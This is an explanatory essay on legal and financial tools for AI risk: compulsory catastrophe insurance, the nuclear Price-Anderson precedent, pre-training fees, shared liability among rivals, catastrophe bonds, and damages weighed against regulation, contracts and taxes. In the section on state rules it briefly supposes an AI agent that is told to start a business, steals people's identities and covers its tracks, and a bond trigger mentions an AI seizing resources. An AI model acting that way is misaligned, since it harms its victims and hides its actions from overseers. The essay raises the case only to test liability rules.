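Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only where customers were already taking too little care and the insurer's efforts outweigh *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured customers to take less care. Studies of pollution fit this argument. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution seems to have done little good and sometimes made things worse, but insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced them.

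Trout contrasts two ways of writing the requirement.

| | The version Trout expects to do little | The version Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many harms, including small product accidents | Named catastrophes, which the insurer can't exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
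| Who may sell it | Anyone, including an insurer the developer owns | A highly rated insurer that no single developer owns |

An insurer with many small policies can learn from claims, but one that could lose $2 billion on a single developer has to work out in advance what might go wrong. Without the ban on company-owned insurers, Google and Microsoft could insure themselves, and no outsider would check their judgement. Trout also wants strict liability, because under negligence an insurer can save money by helping its customers win in court.

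Such a policy may not be available. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of that amount each year, while cyber insurance usually costs 0.05% to 0.5%. He expects no insurer to sell cover above about $500 million. Governments would therefore have to encourage developers to set up a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own, or threaten to make insurance companies pool the risk.

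At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic takes in within two days at its recent rate. Anthropic could afford that, but the premium would do little for safety if every developer paid the same percentage. Trout accepts that insurers would struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Insurers could still charge more for wider use of a model, or refuse cover to a developer that skipped a particular precaution.

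The amounts are also small compared with the worst cases. Two billion dollars is 0.2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, proposes that the leading laboratories insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author first thought this kind of liability would be close to a total ban on advanced AI, then decided it would be modestly better than one. The largest insurance policies today cover up to roughly $10 billion according to Weil and $20 billion according to Trout.

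Insurers have a mixed record on rare disasters. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped well with COVID-19, but insurers that covered businesses for lost trade had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers price a risk reasonably well once they have thought of it. This makes it worth paying people to imagine new ways AI could go wrong.

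Many insurers are excluding AI from business policies, but a few are starting to cover it. By late 2025, specialists such as Armilla, Testudo and Trout's employer, AIUC, were offering AI insurance, as were the large insurers Munich Re and Chubb. Trout says existing policies fall far short of the catastrophe cover he has in mind.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection, that strict liability could greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure against injury. If that increase exceeds the value of the extra safety, the rule makes the people it was meant to protect worse off.

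### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power began with a similar shortage of insurance. Utilities wouldn't build plants without affordable coverage, and insurers wouldn't sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, capped their liability, and had the government cover losses above the private insurance. Insurers pooled their money to form American Nuclear Insurers.

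The pool sends engineers to inspect plants and adds a surcharge for the riskier ones. The government set the fee for its own guarantee much more crudely, by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. As Trout points out, the only way to reduce that fee was to design a smaller plant.

The private insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. The latest official estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of the accident record found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

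However, the pool did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Afterwards, nuclear operators set up their own inspection body and a mutual insurer, which requires membership of that body and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout thinks mutuals do better because the customers pay for one another's mistakes and therefore monitor one another.

Weil opposes copying the Act for AI. Limiting liability leaves the public to bear the largest losses, which are the ones he most wants developers to worry about. He argues that the limit made more sense for nuclear power because regulators knew how to make a reactor safe, while nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. This seems right if the aim is deterrence. A government that mainly wanted to pay victims quickly might still prefer the nuclear scheme.

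### A fee before training

Trout proposes a government scheme, mandatory for developers, to cover risks that no insurer would take. Before each large training run, even if there had been no near miss, the developer would pay a fee equal to the expected cost of the catastrophic risk it was adding. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million.

The estimate would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who have a reason to give low answers. Trout would pay people for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If respondents guess on average that 15% of the others will say "1 in 1,000", and 30% actually say it, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, anyone who expects most others to answer honestly then does best by answering honestly too. The government would also exclude a developer's own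 answers when setting that developer's fee, and would impose fines for collusion.

The bonus rewards experts for giving honest opinions, but they could all be wrong. They have never seen the disaster they are pricing, so no one can check their answers against events. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. He would spend part of the fees on safety research, topping up projects that several developers had chosen to fund.

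### Making rivals pay

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other leading companies would cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power and AI revenue.

The developer with $20 billion turned down a $100 million precaution against a $200 billion disaster because it would save the company only $20 million a year. If four rivals had to pay the remaining $180 billion in equal parts, the precaution would also save each of them $45 million a year. They could each give the developer $20 million to take the precaution, and all five companies would be at least as well off as without it.

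The four would have to agree first. None of them would gain by paying the missing $80 million alone, and each would prefer the other three to pay. They would also need to know what the developer was doing, which it has commercial reasons to hide. An agreement to slow down together could lead to an antitrust suit. Friedman hopes that the shared bill would push companies towards mutual insurance and sharing their safety tools.

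The nuclear industry's experience is discouraging. In 1975 Congress required all operators to pay a share of the cost of any major accident after it happened. Trout notes that they didn't form a mutual insurer or police themselves effectively until after Three Mile Island, once they had started paying premiums in advance.

The shares could also weaken the incentive if they depend on computing power and revenue, because a careful company would then pay as much as a careless one of the same size, as with the government's nuclear fee. Even together, the companies could pay only a limited amount. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and a bill of that size would probably ruin every company in the group.

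### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through *catastrophe bonds*. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI:

1. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. The AI developer pays the investors a yearly return.
3. If a defined disaster occurs, some or all of the money goes towards the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

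The developer would pay every year, before any disaster, so the money would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. To reward precautions, the payment would be smaller if the developer got a better independent safety score.

The article assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top for taking on an unfamiliar risk, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests this could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The 2% is a guess, and even $5 billion would cover only 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

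Defining the disaster that would release the money is also hard. A court ruling would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly, but perhaps when no great harm had occurred. Counting losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about blame, but would make each developer pay for the others' failures.

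Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually coincide with a stock market crash, but an AI disaster probably would. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. It adds that if the bonds didn't sell at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But the bonds might equally fail to sell because investors don't understand them.

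### Who guesses, and who pays for a bad guess

All these schemes need someone to estimate a risk that nobody has measured. They differ in who makes the estimate and who loses money when it is wrong.

| Proposal | Who estimates the risk | When the developer pays | If the estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for near misses (Weil) | A jury, after hearing experts | After a related accident, often by years | Too low, and the developer takes too little care; too high, and a useful product may disappear |
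| Warning-sign formula (*Foom Liability*) | The legislature, when it picks the multiplier | After a related accident | Every award is wrong until the legislature changes the formula |
| Surcharge on ordinary accidents (Chen and Hua) | A court or legislature | After each ordinary accident | Too low, and machines get too much autonomy; too high, and makers may cut useful autonomy |
| Compulsory insurance (Trout) | The insurer | Every year of cover | Too low, and the insurer loses money; too high, and the developer may be unable to release |
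| Government fee (Trout) | Surveyed experts | Before each training run | Too low, and taxpayers or victims bear the difference; the next survey can correct it |
| Shared liability (Friedman) | Each rival, for its own planning | After a catastrophe, though rivals may spend on prevention earlier | Too low, and rivals do little to restrain one another |
| Catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers) | Investors, using a safety score | Every year of the bond | Too low, and investors lose their money; too high, and developers may not issue the bonds |

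Insurers and bondholders have the best reason to get the estimate right, because they lose their own money if it is too low. But they can lose only what they have committed, so they have no more reason than the developer to consider losses far above that amount. Juries and surveyed experts can consider the whole loss, but they lose no money if their estimate is wrong.

None of the schemes would do much to deter a developer in a country that ignored them. Weil warns that strict rules could push AI development abroad, where an American court might find few assets to seize. Governments that build their own systems often can't be sued, and even if they were, their officials wouldn't pay the damages themselves.

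Damages for near misses and compulsory insurance could work well together. If a $1 billion award might follow a $10 million accident, the insurer would have to account for the larger sum when setting its premium, and the developer would start paying for the catastrophic risk on the day of release. The insurer would also have a strong reason to look for the failures that lead to near misses. But California and New York don't allow insurance against punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves. A legislature that wanted both would have to change that rule or classify the near-miss damages as non-punitive.

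## How do damages compare with regulation, taxes and private contracts?

Compulsory insurance and fees charged before training are partly regulation, because an official has to set the amount of cover or the fee. If officials are involved anyway, they could instead tell developers which precautions to take, as aviation regulators tell airlines how often to inspect an engine.

### Shavell's four tests

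Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares damages with safety rules on four points:

- *Knowledge*: the company chooses its own precautions under liability, and officials choose them under regulation. The choice should go to whoever understands the risk better.
- *Ability to pay*: damages don't deter a company from causing harm it could never pay for, but a rule can still bind it.
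- *Escaping lawsuits*: damages also fail if victims are unlikely to sue. An inspector doesn't need a victim.
- *Running costs*: courts cost nothing until someone gets hurt, while an agency costs money every year. But each lawsuit is expensive, so the comparison depends on how often harm happens.

Shavell thinks the law already broadly follows these tests, leaving most everyday accidents to the courts and directly restricting serious hazards to health and the environment. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives two examples. When people cut down a tree in their garden, the threat of a lawsuit is a cheaper way to make them careful than a permit system. For air pollution, rules are cheaper than having everyone who breathes the air sue the polluters.

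### Three harms from AI

Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, imagines a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to compare American and European law on people who unknowingly buy stolen goods. When Sarel tried this in January 2023, ChatGPT answered that both generally protect the buyer, but an American buyer can't become the legal owner of something a thief has sold. A lawyer who repeated the mistake in court could harm a client.

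Damages suit this kind of harm fairly well. The developer can measure how often its model gets the law wrong, while a regulator would struggle to write rules for answers on every subject. The developer can afford to pay, and the saved conversation shows what the model wrote. Courts would spend time only on answers that did real damage. (The lawyer should have checked too, so the client might reasonably sue both.)

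No single developer knows much about a slow decline in the quality of public information. Each can count its own model's errors, but can't measure what voters believe after using several companies' models. An agency that could demand data from all the companies would know more. Damages can't do much about this kind of harm, because no voter has a legal claim.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest rules requiring developers to guard against election interference. But an agency that policed accuracy in general would have to decide what was true, which is a dangerous power to give a government. Narrower rules seem safer, such as requiring developers to publish error rates and share data with outside researchers.

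Suppose that someone with little training uses a model to make and release a pathogen that kills 20,000 people. The developer knows most about the model, but the government knows more about pathogens and about who is trying to obtain them. No developer could easily pay $200 billion in damages, and some would owe nothing. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts tend to excuse a company that couldn't have foreseen how someone else would misuse its product. AI companies have publicly warned about this danger, which weakens that defence, but some courts have protected gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse. Regulation would cost little by comparison, because only a few companies build the most capable models.

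| | Bad advice to one user | Decline in public information | Mass-casualty misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer | Nobody yet, though an agency could collect data from every company | The developer about the model, the government about the threat |
| Can the developer pay? | Yes | Unknown, because the harm has no price | Not in full, for most developers |
| Would victims sue? | Often, if the loss is large | Hardly ever | Probably, but they might lose |
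| Which costs less to run? | Courts | Rules, if they are narrow | Rules, because there are few companies to inspect |
| Better main tool | Damages | Disclosure rules | Safety rules |

For the last two harms, the tests show more clearly that damages would fail than that regulation would succeed, because an agency could just as easily require a useless precaution as a good one.

### Supporting role or centrepiece?

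Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. They want liability to fill the gap until the United States has proper rules for advanced AI, and to support those rules afterwards. Liability would give developers a reason to obey rules that officials can't easily check, and sometimes to do more than the rules require. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts across many states than a single agency.

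One of their arguments for rules is that liability relies on each company's own view of the risk. They compare this to the *winner's curse*, in which the bidder who most overestimates what something is worth wins the auction. Suppose five developers are each considering a release that would earn $60 million and do $100 million of expected harm. They estimate the harm at $40 million, $70 million, $100 million, $130 million and $160 million. Their average estimate is exactly right, but the most optimistic developer releases anyway. A rule would bind that developer too. (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles proposed their approval policy because of a similar worry.)

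Weil would require insurance, so that an optimistic developer would need a more cautious insurer to agree to a release. Weil's best argument, though, is that a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it does has a reason to look for precautions nobody has invented. Regulators are good at making companies adopt proven methods, but there is no proven method for making a very capable AI system safe. Weil adds that such a developer would adopt the obviously worthwhile precautions without being told, so rules would matter mostly in doubtful cases, where officials are most likely to get them wrong.

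Some harms are too large for any company to pay for, and this is the hardest objection for Weil to answer. Charging for near misses helps only if near misses happen. Chen and Hua also found that limits on risk can work better than damages when research targets extreme risks. Weil accepts that liability has other gaps. For example, Meta might publish a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI might respond by rushing out a system that hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay for that harm, so Weil thinks the open release of models may need direct regulation.

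The two sides agree more than they seem to. Weil calls his insurance requirement "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation, and van der Merwe and colleagues want liability to continue after regulations take effect. They disagree mainly about whether a legislature should build liability or regulation first, and which it should rely on most.

Ramakrishnan, one of the three who argued for a supporting role, has since become more concerned that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He wants officials or independent experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate properly. This partly answers Weil's objection, because an inspector who doesn't know how to remove a danger can still tell whether a company has looked for it.

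Better evidence could settle some of these questions. If a new rule made developers adopt a cheap, effective precaution even though they already faced strict liability, Weil would be wrong that they adopt such precautions without being required to. If models that passed a regulator's tests caused just as many incidents as models that failed, that would suggest regulators don't yet know what to require. Weil's near-miss damages depend on large failures usually following smaller ones with the same cause, and a public record of serious incidents would help show whether they do.

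### Contracts, and people who never signed one

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, worries that liability could halt software's progress. He points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that COVID-19 vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches and social media all developed with some protection from lawsuits. Software mostly avoided liability too, partly because customers accepted contracts that disclaimed all of it. Ball credits software with much of America's growth over the past two decades.

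He doesn't expect this protection to last for AI, and isn't sure it should. He suggests relying more on contracts. When a business started using an AI agent, its AI would negotiate terms with the developer's AI, based on how risky the job was. A florist might get generous cover for mistakes, while a hospital would have to carry more of the risk itself. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers that took part would be immune from tort claims.

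Cars and medical devices also improved while their makers faced lawsuits, which weakens the list of protected technologies as evidence. Viscusi and Moore found that moderate liability was associated with more research. But Ball is right that two businesses can sensibly divide a foreseeable risk by contract, because they know more about the work than a jury would.

Immunity from lawsuits removes a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers. Suppose an agent working for a florist has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 million of damage to a stranger, and a $4,000 safety check would prevent it. If the stranger can sue, the florist and the developer together stand to lose an average of $10,000 a year, so they will pay for the check, however they split the cost. They save $4,000 by skipping it if the stranger can't sue.

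Ball says the contracts could include compensation for bystanders. But as one reader commented under the essay, a bystander has no duty to accept the contract, and the terms she would accept depend on what she is legally entitled to without one. She also can't negotiate beforehand, because she doesn't know whose agent will hurt her.

American law on rocket launches suggests a better arrangement. It makes the companies involved in a launch waive most claims against one another, but requires the launch company to carry insurance or show that it could pay for harm to outsiders. A similar law for AI would let developers and customers divide their own losses by contract while preserving outsiders' right to sue.

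For catastrophes, Ball suggests technical standards or, eventually, shared insurance like the nuclear industry's, rather than relying on contracts. He argues that managers tend not to think about such extreme losses, so liability does little to prevent them.

### One national rule or fifty state ones

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, wants the federal government to stop states from writing their own AI rules. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) summarises his argument that fifty different liability rules would slow innovation and hurt small developers most, and that state governments and judges lack the expertise to apply them consistently. Frazier also argues that it is too early to rely on ordinary tort law, because people haven't yet settled what to expect of AI. He supported a ten-year federal ban on many state AI rules, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes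 to 1 in July 2025.

Weil replies that a lack of government expertise is a reason to prefer liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. Strict liability also doesn't require specific precautions, so it can't create conflicting requirements. This answers the concern about compliance costs well. A developer facing conflicting safety rules might have to build several versions of its model, but if only the damages differ from place to place, it can add up what it expects to owe across the country and build a single version.

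This answer is weaker for negligence, where state courts could disagree on how far a developer must guard against misuse, as they have for gun makers. Small developers would also have to hire lawyers in unfamiliar states. Weil accepts that there is a case for a single federal liability rule, but he objects to blocking state law while Congress passes nothing in its place.

Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill that Weil helped to design, is an example of a narrow state rule. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user was not careless, and the victims may not be able to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would pay if a human who did the same thing would be liable, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the act or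 could have foreseen it.

Ramakrishnan, who prefers a negligence rule, would instead help the same victims get their case to a jury. If a model does something much like a crime, they would not need further proof that the developer was careless. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

### What a tax needs to measure

A tax can make a company pay for harm without a lawsuit or a list of required precautions. Carbon dioxide is the standard example. A tonne does about the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, and officials can calculate emissions from the fuel a power station burns. At $100 a tonne, a station that emits 2 million tonnes a year pays $200 million. If a filter would remove half of the emissions for $60 million a year, the station saves $40 million a year by installing it.

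Damages would work badly for carbon emissions, because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil argues that AI mostly poses the opposite problem. Victims can often trace a harm to one system, but nobody can directly measure how much risk a developer is creating.

The things officials could measure and tax are poor substitutes for harm. Suppose two developers train models with the same amount of computing power, and one spends an extra $10 million on removing dangerous biology from the training data. Both would owe the same tax on computing, so the careful developer would end up $10 million poorer than the other. If officials instead taxed each word a model produced, a developer would owe far more for translating a novel than for a page of instructions for making a weapon.

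Such taxes could still reduce how much AI companies build or sell, which might be worth doing if nearly all large models were dangerous. But they wouldn't encourage developers to make a model of a given size any safer. The government's fee for nuclear plants had the same fault.

A tax makes more sense for pollution from data centres, because officials can measure it. Trout's fee, charged before training, relies on experts' estimates rather than measurements.

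### Rules as a minimum, with damages on top

Few industries are governed by only one of these tools. American drug makers, for example, must test a new drug before they sell it, and patients can still sue afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains why combining regulation and liability can work better than using either alone. Officials can't see how risky each company is, so they set one rule for everyone. Damages lead riskier companies to take more care than safer ones, but companies take too little care overall if some harms never lead to payment.

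Three hypothetical developers have systems that would do $10 million, $50 million and $300 million of harm a year without precautions. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and halves the harm, while a full one costs $30 million and cuts it by 80%. Courts make developers pay for 30% of the harm they do. The last column adds the harm to the cost of the programmes.

| Policy | Low-risk developer | Medium-risk developer | High-risk developer | Total yearly cost |
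|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | No programme | Basic | Full | $135 million |
| Damages alone | No programme | No programme | Full | $150 million |
| Best single rule, no damages | Full | Full | Full | $162 million |
| Basic rule plus damages | Basic | Basic | Full | $140 million |
| Basic rule, and compliance prevents lawsuits | Basic | Basic | Basic | $210 million |

The combination comes closest to the ideal. It also uses a weaker rule than regulation alone would, because the prospect of damages already persuades the high-risk developer to buy the full programme. If courts made developers pay for only 5% of the harm, that developer would do no more than the rule required, and the full programme would again be the best rule. This is the likely position for catastrophes, where damages add little and the rule has to do nearly all the work. (With only a few leading AI developers, a regulator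 might also be able to write a separate rule for each, which would make regulation more attractive than it is in the table.)

Kolstad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for another reason. In their model, companies can pay damages and are always sued, but don't know how much care a court will consider reasonable. Suppose a company already takes the right amount of care and still causes $20 million of expected harm a year. It has a 50% chance of losing in court after an accident, and spending another $1 million on precautions would prevent $1 million of harm.

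- If courts are fairly predictable, the extra $1 million might cut the chance of losing by 10 percentage points. That saves $2 million in damages, plus $500,000 from the reduced harm, so the company takes more care than it should.
- If courts are very unpredictable, it might cut the chance by only 2 points. The saving is then $400,000 plus $500,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company takes less care than it should.

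A minimum safety rule makes companies more careful because they know that no court will accept less. This helps when courts are unpredictable but makes things worse when companies are already too careful. When the rule helps, the best minimum is normally below the ideal level of care, because uncertainty about how a court will rule pushes companies above the minimum.

In 1987, Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as their example of an unpredictable field, and AI seems the closest equivalent now. Their result depends on a clear rule that is always enforced, which is optimistic for AI. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that the proof needs a mild extra assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that combining liability and regulation can also help when money can't fully compensate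 a victim, as with a death.

A government can regulate developers with or without making those that follow the rules immune from lawsuits. By default, American courts treat compliance as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. Some federal approvals give more protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits over its safety, and in 2009 that approval of a drug generally doesn't.

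Ball suggests immunity as one compromise, and it would make a developer's costs much easier to predict. But the last row of the table shows that with immunity, the high-risk developer drops from the full programme to the basic one, and the total cost rises by $70 million a year. A regulator could require the full programme from everyone, but this would still cost $22 million more than the basic rule with damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues also fear that immunity would freeze safety methods at whatever the rules required, while the field is still learning what works.

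The case for immunity is stronger when a product does a lot of good for people who don't pay for it, since damages on top of a strict rule might drive it off the market. A legislature could also protect compliant developers only from punitive damages. Developers would still owe victims their actual losses, so they would have some reason to do more than the rules require. But Weil's near-miss damages are punitive, so a legislature that wanted to keep them would have to exempt them from this protection.
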